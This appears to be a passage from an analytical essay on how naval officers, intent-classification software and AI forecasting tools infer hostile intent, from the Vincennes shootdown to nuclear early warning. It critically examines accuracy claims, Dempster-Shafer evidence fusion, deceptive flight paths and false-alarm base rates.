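| Nearness to an airway | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, 3 to 4 miles off centre | Slightly, in favour of an airliner |
| Radar signals | None detected | Hardly, because F-14s could fly with their radar off and the ship had not detected the airliner's weather radar |

The participants seemed to begin by guessing the type of aircraft, which activated what the researchers call a template. A template consists of a set of relevant cues, the range of values expected for each, and a starting level of threat. An officer who took an aircraft for an airliner looked at different cues from one who took it for a fighter, so the first guess partly determined what evidence the officer saw.

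Participants did not appear to change templates when data conflicted with the one they were using. In about 36% of cases with unexpected data, they explained the data in a way that let them keep the template. Some explanations attributed the data to another cause, while others attributed it to something the aircraft's crew might be planning. Rogers may have given the second kind of explanation for the missing radar signals. He had held fire at 20 miles because of their absence, but he later noted that F-14s could fly without emitting any.

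Officers also responded more to surprises in single important cues than to the overall pattern, and they gave higher threat ratings to aircraft that fitted their expectations less well. This can be sensible, but it can also make an unusual airliner seem suspicious. A sailor who checked the timetable did not find Flight 655, partly because it was 27 minutes late. According to Cox, the dark control room and a difference in time zones also contributed. Rogers also counted the aircraft's distance from the centre of the airway against it, because the airliners he had seen kept closer to the centre.

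These studies came a decade or more after the shootdown, and Navy crews had probably learned from it, so the weights may differ from those officers used in 1988. Liebhaber and Feher also report that threat ratings from an algorithm built on the findings correlated at about 0.71 with those of 17 officers. The correlation measures how well the algorithm imitated the officers, and such an algorithm may also copy their mistakes.

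### Testing a decision aid

The TADMUS display was meant to support officers' judgement without replacing it. One panel showed a track's history and compared its position with the range of each side's weapons. Another listed evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. For example, if assessing an aircraft as a threat depended on assuming it was armed, the officer might send a friendly aircraft to look.

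Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the display with eight expert teams. Each team ran two simulated missions with it and two without it, and the researchers varied the order to cancel out the effects of practice. At set moments, they asked the teams which aircraft or ships mattered most, then compared the answers with those of five independent experts.

Teams with the display identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through the missions, but not towards the end, when the threats may have been obvious anyway. They were more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking each other for basic data. The display made no difference to how often they warned aircraft or illuminated them with fire-control radar.

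The results are encouraging about awareness but provide little evidence about the error on the Vincennes. Quicker defensive action is an improvement only if the threat is real, and the researchers did not report how often teams fired on harmless aircraft. Officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding such mistakes, but they spent more time looking at the panels that gave quick summaries. The designers also tested their own system and could not measure each panel's effect separately.

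A later version included an arrow that showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crowe had suggested something similar after finding that the large screens on the Vincennes did not display altitude. Such an arrow would have been a simple way to correct the crew's false belief that Flight 655 was descending, without inferring the pilot's intent.

### Naval crews and missile warning officers

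Recognition depends on experience. Naval crews in the Gulf saw airliners every day and soon learned whether an aircraft had landed in Dubai or turned back to Iran. Missile warning officers have seen many tests and conventional strikes, so they can learn what a real launch looks like. But nobody has seen a nuclear missile attack, so their template for one has to come from doctrine and exercises.

Even naval crews got poor feedback on their judgments of intent. When an Iranian fighter turned away after a warning, its pilot might have abandoned an attack or never planned one. The Vincennes had also never been in combat before that day.

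A ship's crew can test its guess about an aircraft's intent by warning the aircraft and watching how it responds. Carlson said that Iranian military aircraft went home when his ship illuminated them with fire-control radar. A ballistic missile cannot answer a radio call or turn back, so a warning officer has to look for other sensor data or ask the government that launched it.

The effect of expectation probably carries over to nuclear early warning, because it does not depend on the kind of object on the screen. Petrov's belief that a real attack would be massive helped him dismiss a false alarm, but an officer who had been hearing for days that war was close might explain away the same gaps in the data. Separate sensors offer some protection if the people reading them report what they see before hearing others' conclusions. The Sides and the Vincennes shared radar data automatically, but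 Carlson's doubts never reached Rogers.

Waiting is also riskier for a ship's captain than for a president with submarines safely at sea. Crowe argued that Rogers had to treat the aircraft as hostile until he could rule that out, because a captain who waited too long could lose his ship. The president could wait and still be able to retaliate.

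## Software that infers intent from the movement of aircraft

Liebhaber and Feher's algorithm imitated the way naval officers rate threats. Other engineers have tried to write software that infers an aircraft's intent directly from its track. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes a complete system of this kind for a combat aircraft, developed with funding from India's Aeronautical Development Agency. The system labels each target hostile, non-hostile or suspicious, and 93% of its labels were correct in simulated encounters.

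### From radar measurements to a label

The software processes data in one-second blocks, each containing 50 readings of the target's altitude, velocity, acceleration, turn rate and radar cross-section (how strongly it reflects radar). Three machine-learning classifiers separately estimate the probability that the target belongs to each of eight types, from air-to-air missiles to airliners. On their own, the classifiers are right 74% to 81% of the time.

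The software then converts these probabilities into beliefs under Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of weighing evidence that lets some belief stay uncommitted. It multiplies each classifier's probabilities by the classifier's accuracy and assigns the rest to "unknown". If a classifier with 81% accuracy puts the probability of a bomber at 90%, the belief in a bomber is 0.73, the belief in "unknown" is 0.19, and the remaining 0.08 is spread over the other types.

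Bombers and airliners move so similarly in the data that the classifiers often confuse them, so the software can also assign belief to "bomber or airliner". If the beliefs are 0.40 for a bomber and 0.30 for an airliner, 0.60 moves to the joint category, leaving about 0.06 for a bomber and 0.04 for an airliner. Bhutia and colleagues argue that a pilot is better off with an uncertain answer than a wrong one. That seems right, but when they scored whole tracks, they counted "bomber or airliner" as a correct answer for a bomber. This inflates the reported accuracy of 89%, because a pilot most needs to know which of the two it is.

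Next, the software adds up the beliefs at each of three threat levels. It also calculates the fraction of the second in which the distance between the target and the pilot's aircraft is shrinking, the fraction in which the target's nose points towards the pilot, and the fraction in which the target is behind the pilot and heading in broadly the same direction. A target that meets these conditions counts as attacking. A decision tree, which classifies by working through a series of simple tests, turns the six numbers into probabilities for the three intent labels. The researchers defined the labels as follows.

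| Type of target | Attacking | Not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter, bomber or air-to-air missile | Hostile | Suspicious |
| Military helicopter, small drone or uncertain type | Hostile or suspicious | Non-hostile |
| Airliner, civilian helicopter or small civilian aircraft | Suspicious | Non-hostile |

The definitions overlap in the middle row, where an attacking military helicopter counts as both hostile and suspicious. They are otherwise rigid, so a fighter is never classed as non-hostile, even when it is flying away, and an airliner is never classed as hostile.

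Flight 655 was closing on the Vincennes, so these definitions would have labelled it suspicious if it was identified as an airliner and hostile if it was identified as an F-14. The crew mistook it for an F-14, and the software might have done the same, because its simulated airliners fly at 75 to 105 metres per second and Flight 655 was flying at about 198 when the Vincennes fired. In this dataset, fighters and, oddly, helicopters fly at that speed.

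### Combining beliefs that conflict

The software has to merge the beliefs from its classifiers, and then merge each second's result with the earlier results. The standard method, Dempster's rule, multiplies each belief from one source by each belief from the other and assigns the product to whatever the two beliefs have in common.

Suppose source A gives 0.6 to an attack and 0.4 to "unknown", while source B gives 0.7 to no attack and 0.3 to "unknown".

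| | B: no attack (0.7) | B: unknown (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| **A: attack (0.6)** | Contradiction, 0.42 | Attack, 0.18 |
| **A: unknown (0.4)** | No attack, 0.28 | Unknown, 0.12 |

"Attack" and "no attack" cannot both be true, so Dempster's rule discards the 0.42 of belief assigned to the two together and divides the other three numbers by the remaining 0.58. This gives about 0.31 for an attack, 0.48 for no attack and 0.21 for "unknown".

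An officer who saw only these three numbers would not know that the sources had contradicted each other, because a single, mildly uncertain source could have produced the same result. A contradiction ought to make an officer less sure, but the result looks more certain than either source, since the belief in "unknown" has fallen to 0.21 from 0.4 and 0.3. In November 1979, the disagreement between NORAD's display and its sensors was the best evidence that something was wrong with the computers, and Dempster's rule would have removed that disagreement from the result.

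Another rule, devised by the computer scientist Ronald Yager, moves the contradictory belief to "unknown". In this example it gives 0.18 for an attack, 0.28 for no attack and 0.54 for "unknown". This reflects the disagreement better, but Bhutia and colleagues object that it gives a pilot little to act on. When their classifiers disagree about whether a target is a bomber or an airliner, they move the conflicting belief to the category "bomber or airliner", which at least rules out the other types.

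Dempster's rule causes a different problem when software applies it every second. It treats each second as independent evidence, although successive seconds of one track provide nearly the same evidence. If source A reported its 0.6 for an attack ten times in a row, the combined belief in an attack would exceed 0.999. A report from source B would then hardly change it. A target would keep its hostile label long after it had turned away.

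The results fit this explanation. The decision tree reached 93% accuracy when it judged each second separately, but only 85% when Dempster's rule combined the seconds. Bhutia and colleagues therefore have the software measure the distance between new and old evidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the distance passes a threshold, the software discards the old evidence and starts again from the new. Sources A and B are about 0.65 apart. If that exceeded the threshold and B was the newer source, the software would discard A's warning and report 0.7 for no attack and 0.3 for "unknown".

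This brought accuracy back to 93%, the same as the decision tree alone. The researchers see the benefit as higher confidence in correct labels. That would help a pilot only if the confidence matched how often the software was right, and the accuracy figures do not show whether it did.

They also say Dempster-Shafer theory has the advantage of needing no prior probabilities. But a pilot in busy civilian airspace has good reason to expect airliners, and training software on equal numbers of all eight types leaves out that information.

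### What the 93% measures

No public dataset of real engagements exists, so Bhutia and colleagues generated their own, with 500 tracks of 20 seconds for each type. An optimisation program searched for tracks that stayed within each type's limits on speed, altitude and turning. For attacking segments, it also searched for tracks in which the target pointed at the pilot's aircraft and closed on it.

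The software's designers then labelled each second as attacking or not with the same geometric rules that the decision tree receives as input, so the software was largely recovering their definition of an attack. Many of its remaining errors probably came from mistaking the type of aircraft. The simulated targets had no intentions, so the test could not show whether the software inferred intent correctly.

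In one of the paper's demonstrations, the software labels an air-to-air missile hostile as it approaches, then changes the label to suspicious when the missile veers away. Whoever fired the missile presumably still wanted it to hit. The new label reflects a change in the missile's course, which is useful for a pilot to know but isn't new evidence of intent.

Other researchers have the same difficulty, because nobody can look up what a pilot intended. Teng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A GRU-Based Method for Predicting Intention of Aerial Targets*, used seven labels, including attack, retreat and feint. A computer assigned the labels by rule, and experts corrected the ambiguous ones. Perrusquía, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering drone intentions using control physics informed machine learning*, acknowledge that intention cannot be observed and use types of flight, such as mapping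 or package delivery, as a proxy.

Perrusquía and colleagues also tried to infer a drone's objective with inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would make the observed behaviour the best choice. They point out that different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Their measure classed fast circles and helixes as anomalous and slow ones as normal, so a hobbyist's drone might be mistaken for a threat because it was flying fast.

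Even if the labels were perfect, high accuracy on familiar patterns would be weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. To test this, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *AeroIntent*, wrote 22 simulation programs for drones with five missions: transit, reconnaissance, probing a boundary, strike and escape. For each mission, they kept one program out of the training data and tested the software on it, so the software had to identify a familiar goal pursued in an unfamiliar way.

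The best model, which combined radar data with a camera image, was right 71.6% of the time. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of model for sequences, was right 53.5% of the time using the radar track alone. The tasks differ, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 93%, but they suggest how much a new tactic can reduce accuracy.

The best model recognised 94% of strikes but only 24% of probes, in which a drone tests a boundary without committing to an attack. The best model without a camera recognised 3% of probes. The distinction between strikes and probes matters to a defender because shooting down a probe might start a fight that the other side had not yet decided on.

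### Reasoning backwards from actions to goals

Cognitive scientists have a method that comes closer to inferring intent. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand others by working backwards from what they do to the goal that would explain it. In symbols,

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

This is Bayes' rule again. The last term is the prior probability of the goal. The middle term comes from a model of how someone with that goal would act, which usually assumes that people choose sensible ways to reach their goals. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) gives a common version, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is how well the action serves the goal and β is how reliably the actor picks the best option. If β is zero, the actor behaves at random, so the actions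 provide no evidence about the goal. If β is very large, a single detour on the way to a goal almost rules that goal out.

In an invented example, an aircraft is following an airway to an airport, with a warship off to one side. An observer puts the probability that the aircraft is heading for the ship at 10%. At a certain point, 80% of pilots bound for the ship would turn towards it, and so would 10% of those bound for the airport, perhaps to avoid weather. If the aircraft turns, the probability rises to 47%, and if it stays on the airway, the probability falls to 2.4%.

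The result depends heavily on the prior. With even prior odds, the same turn would have raised the probability to 89%. Yet *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) notes that earlier models typically treat all goals as equally likely. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) instead gives more weight to goals that are easier to reach, but ease would be a poor guide to whether a pilot wants to attack.

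In inverse planning, the designer supplies a model of how people plan, so the software does not need a label for every track. But somebody still has to list the goals and describe how a person would pursue each one. Software that assumes good planning might mistake a lost pilot for one with a hostile goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) relaxes that assumption, so that software can infer the goals of someone who makes mistakes and backtracks.

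*Joint Object Tracking and Intent Recognition* (Liang, Ahmad and Godsill, 2023) applies similar reasoning to real radar data. It defines intent as an aircraft's destination and models the aircraft's motion as though a spring were pulling it there. The software tests many possible destinations and gives more weight to those that best explain the radar measurements. In one test near Antwerp, it put the probability that an object was heading into a protected area above 50% up to 20 to 30 seconds before the object entered.

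The researchers describe this as revealing malicious intent. However, they had drawn an artificial protected area near the radar for the test, so the operator was presumably not trying to violate it. The software correctly predicted a destination, but the label "malicious" depended on the boundary the researchers had added.

### Opponents who feign a pattern

Anyone who knows how an observer infers intent can use the same reasoning to mislead them. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* applies the idea harmlessly, choosing an animated character's movements so that viewers infer a particular goal. Military researchers study the hostile version as deceptive path planning. The planner in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), for example, exploits an observer's expectation that everyone will take the best route to their goal.

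In the invented case above, an attacker who knew the observer's model could stay on the airway 90% of the time, as airliners do. Staying on the airway would then not be evidence for or against an attack, and the probability of one should remain at 10%. Software still built on the assumption that attackers turn early would lower it to 2.4%, leaving the observer less wary than someone who ignored the track.

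This gives some support to Admiral Crowe's argument that an attacker could behave like an airliner. An observer can still estimate how often attackers disguise themselves and include that in P(actions | goal), but the estimate would have to come from intelligence or experience rather than from the track.

Deception also has a limit, because an attacker must eventually go to the target. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) describes a "last deceptive point" on every path and a radius around the goal within which pretending is no longer worthwhile. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) reports that a drone classifier with six intent classes can distinguish an attack only in the last five to eight seconds of a 30-second window, when the drone stops changing heading and begins its final descent. The software may therefore be most reliable when little time is left to respond.

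The designers could add deception to the training data, but labelling would again be a problem. Teng and colleagues included feints, which their model sometimes confused with attacks. The computer that labelled their data needed some rule to tell feints from attacks, but a skilled opponent would try to make the two look the same. An opponent could also change tactics as the software improved. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) already examines how to mislead an observer that learns. Bhutia and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model deceptive behaviour, which they describe as common in real combat.

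### Whether prediction is enough

A defender of this approach might reply that this matters little, because a pilot who knows where another aircraft will be in the next few seconds can avoid it without knowing why it is coming. Intent includes what an actor has decided to do next, so a good prediction of the next move might even count as inferring intent. Predictions also have the advantage that anyone can check them against the radar a moment later.

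*Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (Fu and Yang, 2026) describes software that controls a simulated drone as it tries to reach a target area guarded by five enemy drones. An LSTM uses each enemy's recent movements to predict its next position and heading, which Fu and Yang call its intent. The predictions were 80.2% accurate.

With the predictions, the drone completed 88% of its missions, compared with 80% without them. Over 50 runs, that is a difference of only four missions, which could easily be due to chance. The enemy also detected the drone less often, 0.24 times per mission instead of 1.15, which is better evidence that prediction helped. But the enemy drones always patrolled until they detected an intruder and then intercepted it, and human pilots may be less predictable.

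Predicting an aircraft's path without knowing its intent works well when acting on a wrong prediction does little harm. A wrong prediction would only have made Fu and Yang's drone take a longer route. Path prediction is much less useful for deciding whether to shoot. Software could have correctly predicted that Flight 655 would come towards the Vincennes, but the crew still would not have known whether it was going to attack or fly over.

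### What carries over to ballistic missiles

An aircraft's pilot keeps making choices that an observer can interpret. With a ballistic missile, the attacker makes the important choices before or during launch. Once the missile is coasting, its path is easy to predict, and more tracking provides almost no new evidence of the attacker's goals beyond a better estimate of the target area. That area is some evidence of purpose, since missiles aimed at silos suggest a different plan from missiles aimed at a capital.

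The geometric rules would be of little use because software applying them would classify any missile heading for North America as hostile, even one launched by accident or one that strayed during a test.

Restarting the inference when new evidence conflicts with old makes sense for an aircraft, whose pilot can change course, but it could be dangerous in missile warning. A coasting missile cannot change course, so a sensor or computer fault is a more likely explanation for a sudden reversal in the evidence. The software should then flag the contradiction and keep the earlier data.

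The "unknown" category would be more useful. In the first minutes of the 1983 alarm, Soviet radars could not yet have detected a missile from Montana. A program could have assigned all of the radars' belief to "unknown" instead of wrongly interpreting their empty screens as 0.7 for no attack. Dempster's rule would then have left the satellite's evidence unchanged until the radars could detect a missile.

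Inverse planning could also apply to a salvo, because an attacker chooses the number, timing and targets of its missiles. Petrov reasoned that an American first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, which amounts to a low estimate of P(actions | goal). Somebody would have to supply the software with a similar estimate.

*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) notes that most research on deceptive paths assumes the observer can only watch. This is a serious simplification for aircraft, which a ship can challenge, but it is more accurate for a missile in flight.

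Hypersonic gliders, which ride a rocket up and then manoeuvre through the atmosphere, fall in between. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) estimates that a glider released from orbit could travel more than 6,000 kilometres and veer up to about 1,400 kilometres sideways, so its early path would not reveal a target area. The paper describes such a weapon as impractical, but any glider that can turn this far could feign one target before heading for another. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) cites research that combines predictions of where a glider could land with "attack intention inference". A glider's turns may well help software narrow down its target, but knowing the target would reveal only part of its owner's intent.

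## Forecasting systems for strategic warning

Strategic warning has to start before there is an aircraft for software to track, when an adversary may still be moving troops, buying supplies or deciding whether to attack. In Project RYaN, the KGB sent officers to look for signs of such preparations. Companies now sell software that searches for these signs in satellite images, news and commercial data. One of them, Rhombus Power, reportedly used its software to forecast Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

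### The Ukraine forecast

The claim became widely known through the Associated Press story *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*. In it, Bajak (2024) wrote that Rhombus, a Silicon Valley contractor, had predicted the full-scale invasion "with 80% certainty four months in advance". He did not name the client, a US government body. The invasion began on 24 February 2022, so the forecast would date from late October 2021.

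Rhombus's software draws on more than 5,000 open-source (publicly or commercially available) data streams in 250 languages, including news, satellite images and data from cyberspace. The company's chief executive, Anshu Roy, described the method in The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (2023). The software first picked out places of strategic importance where activity had changed. It then examined who was there and what they were buying, down to local business transactions near Russian forces. Roy said the people involved were doing what people do "when you're preparing for the long haul".

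That is good evidence of preparation, but a government might prepare for a long stay near a border either to invade or to make a threat credible. Until the invasion began, Ukraine's government and French defence intelligence believed that Russia was bluffing or would not dare. To get from the preparations to 80%, Rhombus needed an estimate of how often governments that prepare on this scale go on to attack. Neither Roy nor Bajak explains where that estimate came from.

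It is also unclear what period the forecast covered, whether the figure changed as February approached, and how often Rhombus had predicted wars that did not happen or missed ones that did. Roy has a commercial interest in the story, as does Stanley McChrystal, the retired general who advises the company and spoke to The National about the value of early notice. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) call the prediction "reportedly accurate" in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, but they cite Bajak's story, so this is not independent confirmation.

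The missing record matters because one success, like Petrov's correct call in 1983, is weak evidence of skill. Suppose two companies both gave the invasion of Ukraine an 80% chance. Eight of the first company's ten forecasts at 80% have come true, but only five of the second company's hundred have. Someone who looked only at the Ukraine forecasts could not tell which company was the better forecaster. Russia also massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrew many of them. If Rhombus's software had put the chance of an invasion at 80% then too, its October forecast would be much less impressive.

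In hindsight, people can also mistake an ambiguous signal for a forecast. Conflict Forecast, a project run by professors Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, looks for patterns in six million news articles from the past 40 years. In April 2023 it registered a surge in Russian media discussion of military activity. The Wagner mercenary group mutinied two months later, and one of the researchers told The National that the surge might have been a sign of it. But Russia was already at war, so more talk of military activity could have preceded many different events, and a mutiny would not have been the obvious guess.

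According to Conflict Forecast, about 90% of conflicts begin within two years of an earlier conflict ending in the same country. A program that predicted renewed fighting wherever a war had just ended would therefore catch most new conflicts but raise some false alarms. It would miss every war that broke out after a long peace. Researchers call predicting these wars the "hard problem", and it probably includes predicting a nuclear attack.

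### How often an alert would be right

Because attacks are rare, even very accurate software would give mostly false alerts. Suppose an adversary attacks once in 30 years and software assesses the danger every day. It raises an alert before 90% of attacks and on 0.1% of days when no attack is coming.

Over thirty years, or about 10,957 days, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day would lead the software to produce about 11 false alerts and an average of 0.9 true ones. Only about 8% of its alerts would be right, even though it would give the correct answer on 99.9% of days.

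| Daily false-alarm rate | False alerts in 30 years | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 110 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 11 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1.1 | 45% |
| 0.001% | 0.11 | 89% |

Better detection would hardly help. If the software caught every attack instead of 90% of them, the share of correct alerts in the second row would still be about 8%. Developers would have to reduce false alarms, and they would then have trouble proving they had done so. After n days without a false alert, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that the daily rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 days without a false alert, or 82 years.

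Developers can collect data faster by running the software on many pairs of countries at once, but they then have to assume that the signs of a war between two small neighbours resemble those of a nuclear attack, which seems doubtful. False alerts would probably cluster in crises and large exercises, when the indicators look worst and a mistake would be most dangerous.

Whether an alert is accurate enough depends on what people will do when they receive it. An alert that is right 8% of the time is still valuable, because the chance of an attack on a given day was about 1 in 11,000 before the alert, roughly 900 times lower. That is enough reason to call in analysts or point more satellites at the area, but far too little to launch missiles.

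### When to warn

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models that decision mathematically and applies the model to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The model's hidden state, which the analyst cannot observe directly, is the position of Japan's aircraft carriers on a map of the Pacific divided into triangles. The carriers' movements depend on their orders, which the analyst cannot see either. The orders specify one of six targets and whether the fleet should go there immediately or may delay.

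The analyst starts on 27 November 1941 with a probability for each target and a belief that the carriers are in Japanese home waters. Every 12 hours, the model does the following:

1. It moves the probabilities across the map, because the fleet could have sailed, and makes moves towards each possible target more likely than moves away from it.
2. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the fleet's position and orders from the latest signal.
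3. It projects the result forward to estimate when the fleet could come within range of each target.
4. It compares the expected cost of an alert now with the expected cost of waiting.

The only signal in the example is radio silence. American listening stations had lost track of the carriers, and naval intelligence concluded that they were still in port. Blum and Paté-Cornell put the probability of silence at 80% if the fleet was in home waters, 80% if it was on the open ocean far from any target, and 20% if it was near China or the Japanese-held islands of the central Pacific, where radio traffic was normally heavy. Silence was therefore evidence against the fleet being near China or those islands. But the likelihood ratio between a carrier in port and one halfway to Hawaii was one, so the silence gave naval intelligence no reason to think port was more likely.

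The model never considered an attack on Pearl Harbor likely. At the start it gave Manila Bay in the Philippines a probability of about 86% and the Hawaiian island of Oahu, where Pearl Harbor lies, less than 10%. Even by 6 December it put the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week at only 2.5%. Yet it issued an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack, because of the costs. In its simplest form, the rule is to warn when

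probability of attack × cost of a missed attack > cost of an alert

Blum and Paté-Cornell set the loss from an unexpected attack on Oahu at 1 and the loss from an alert, such as missed training while the fleet was at sea, at 0.00001. On those figures, a warning is justified if the probability of an attack exceeds 1 in 100,000. The full model also accounts for the time needed to respond, which was two days for Oahu, and the benefit of delaying an alert until it is necessary.

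The date of the alert is less impressive than it looks because it depends on these costs, which no document from 1941 gives and which Blum and Paté-Cornell say they based on their own sense of history. They also knew where the fleet had gone. An army study from July 1941 listed Japan's likely objectives without mentioning Hawaii, but Blum and Paté-Cornell added Oahu because other reports warned that Japan might act "unpredictably". Without it, the model could not have warned of an attack there. They acknowledge that the model can warn only of crises that somebody has already imagined, and that it would never show an analyst that the starting probabilities were wrong. They therefore consider it better suited to tactical than to strategic warning.

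Two other assumptions would matter more in a nuclear crisis. The model treats an attack as certain to happen eventually, so "no alert is ever truly false in this model, only premature". That assumption was reasonable in December 1941, when American commanders thought war with Japan was inevitable, but the most likely outcome of a crisis between nuclear powers is that nobody attacks.

The model also assumes that an alert does not affect what the adversary does next. Sending a fleet to sea in 1941 would probably not have made Japan more likely to attack, but dispersing nuclear bombers might frighten a government into an attack it had not planned. Suppose an alert has a 1 in 10,000 chance of provoking a war that would otherwise not have happened, and that this war would do as much damage as the attack on Oahu. The expected loss from an alert rises from 0.00001 to 0.00011 of that damage, and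 the threshold for warning rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 9,000. If the provoked war is nuclear, the threshold should be higher still. An alert would also prevent less of the damage, because no amount of notice could prevent all the damage from a nuclear attack.

Provocation could also mislead the software. If an alert led one side to disperse its bombers and the other side responded in kind, the first side's warning program would count the response as new evidence of an attack. To discount it, the program would need data on its own side's movements and an estimate of how a frightened but peaceful adversary would react.

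### The Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine

Rhombus uses only open sources. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, was looking for software that would combine open-source data with secret intelligence. Its request for prototypes, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, set a response deadline of 24 September. The request does not describe a fielded system or mention nuclear weapons.

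| Feature | What DIU wants |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data, classified intelligence reports |
| Delay between data arriving and appearing on screen | 5 seconds at most, ideally 2 |
| Volume of data | 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of about 5 gigabytes |
| Alerts | Confidence scores, with transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from |
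| Use of the alerts | By analysts, by people supervising the software, or in automated workflows |

DIU hopes the software will uncover "predictive threat behaviors" that human analysts could not find alone, but it does not define the phrase. It could refer to a missile's next manoeuvre, which operators could check within minutes, or to a country's preparations for war, which is a question of intent. Much of the request concerns easier tasks, such as telling apart objects that are close together and identifying the weapon or country responsible for an event.

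The speed requirement also suggests tactical uses. Peck places the project in missile defence, where operators have to decide quickly how to use a limited supply of interceptors. A few seconds could matter there but would make no difference to a forecast of an invasion four months away. An analyst also could not trace an alert back through its sources in five seconds, so in an automated workflow the record of where the data came from would mainly help investigators afterwards.

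The confidence scores could be misleading if the software used them for both identifying missiles and predicting nuclear attacks. A score of 90% should mean that nine in ten such alerts are right. Engineers can test this for missile identification, because they have recordings of many launches, but not for predictions of nuclear attack, and both scores would look the same on a screen. DIU wants vendors to document their models and test data, which would help evaluators find out which scores have evidence behind them. Linda Weissgold, the CIA's former deputy director of analysis, told Bajak that no president would accept "the black box just told me so" as an explanation.

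There was no public sign of an award for the Synthesis Engine by early December 2026. DIU chose Anduril, DRS Raft and Snowflake to build prototypes for another Space Force project, Project Hydra, according to DefenseScoop's *DIU, Space Force tap 3 companies for tactical C2 prototyping effort* (2026). Hydra is meant to let the Space Force's existing ground systems share data. Snowflake said it had received its agreement in September, more than two months before the article appeared, so DIU may also have made a Synthesis Engine award without announcing it.

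### Many reports from one source

Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine data from different sensors in nuclear warning systems, a method called multi-source fusion, which should reduce false positives and confirm real threats faster. This is a sensible extension of dual phenomenology, since an infrared satellite and a radar are unlikely to produce the same error at the same time.

Intelligence reports and news stories are not necessarily independent. Software that scans news in 250 languages will find the same rumour many times. Suppose the chance of an invasion this month is 1 in 1,000, and five reports arrive, each four times as likely to appear if an invasion is coming as if it isn't. If the reports are independent, they multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, and the probability rises to about 50%. If all five repeat a single rumour, they should count as one report, and the probability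 is only 0.4%.

Blum and Paté-Cornell treat sources that depend on each other as one source. They also update their estimate of a source's reliability as new reports come in, then reinterpret its earlier reports. Both steps require the analyst to know which sources are connected. DIU's record of where data came from would show that two stories came from different newspapers, but it might not show that both journalists had spoken to the same official.

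An adversary can mislead forecasting software by planting false information. Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer quoted by Bajak, compares analysis to doing a jigsaw while someone steals pieces and mixes in others from a different puzzle. If a government planted one false story and it spread, the software might count the copies as dozens of confirmations.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also warn that conclusions become harder to trace to their sources as more datasets and models are combined. For the near term, they recommend several smaller models, each working on different data, with a human analyst comparing the results. This would keep differences between the models' results visible. It would work less well if several companies trained their models on the same public data, because the models could then all make the same mistake.

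### Evaluating the forecasts

In an April 2025 report for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that no AI system could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints. They based this on a literature review and interviews with officials, academics and companies, and did not test any systems themselves. They expected the technology to change quickly, and models have improved a great deal since then, so the conclusion may be out of date for some kinds of event.

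The reasons behind it are less dated. Wars are rare, and nobody has recorded their causes consistently. The same indicator can also mean different things in different places. In one of the report's examples, bread subsidies matter more to stability in Egypt, while oil matters more in Nigeria. Leaders may decide impulsively or hide their decisions, and even secret intelligence often fails to reveal them. A more capable model could read far more evidence about a leader, but it could not find evidence of a decision the leader had not yet made.

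Forecasting systems can be partly tested. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention Raven Sentry, a US military system that predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. Those attacks were frequent, so its users could compare many predictions with what happened. For rarer events, their report proposes giving a model only the information available before Pearl Harbor, the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the Arab Spring, to see whether it would have predicted them. It also proposes testing models on conflicts that never broke out, which is essential because a program that always predicted war would pass a test that included only events that happened.

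Such tests are difficult to run fairly with a language model, because its training data probably includes accounts of Pearl Harbor. It would be better to record every forecast in advance, with a probability and a deadline, and score them all later. Even then, a forecast can change the outcome. The American and British governments publicised their warnings before February 2022. If Russia had called off the invasion in response, Rhombus's forecast would have counted as a false alarm, even if it had been right about Russia's intentions when it was made.

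### Whether AI gives leaders more time

The main argument for these tools is that they could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI in early warning could do this because it recognises patterns faster than people do. She weighs this against the danger of false positives and the scarcity of data from nuclear crises, which makes a system trained on other crises more likely to misread a nuclear one.

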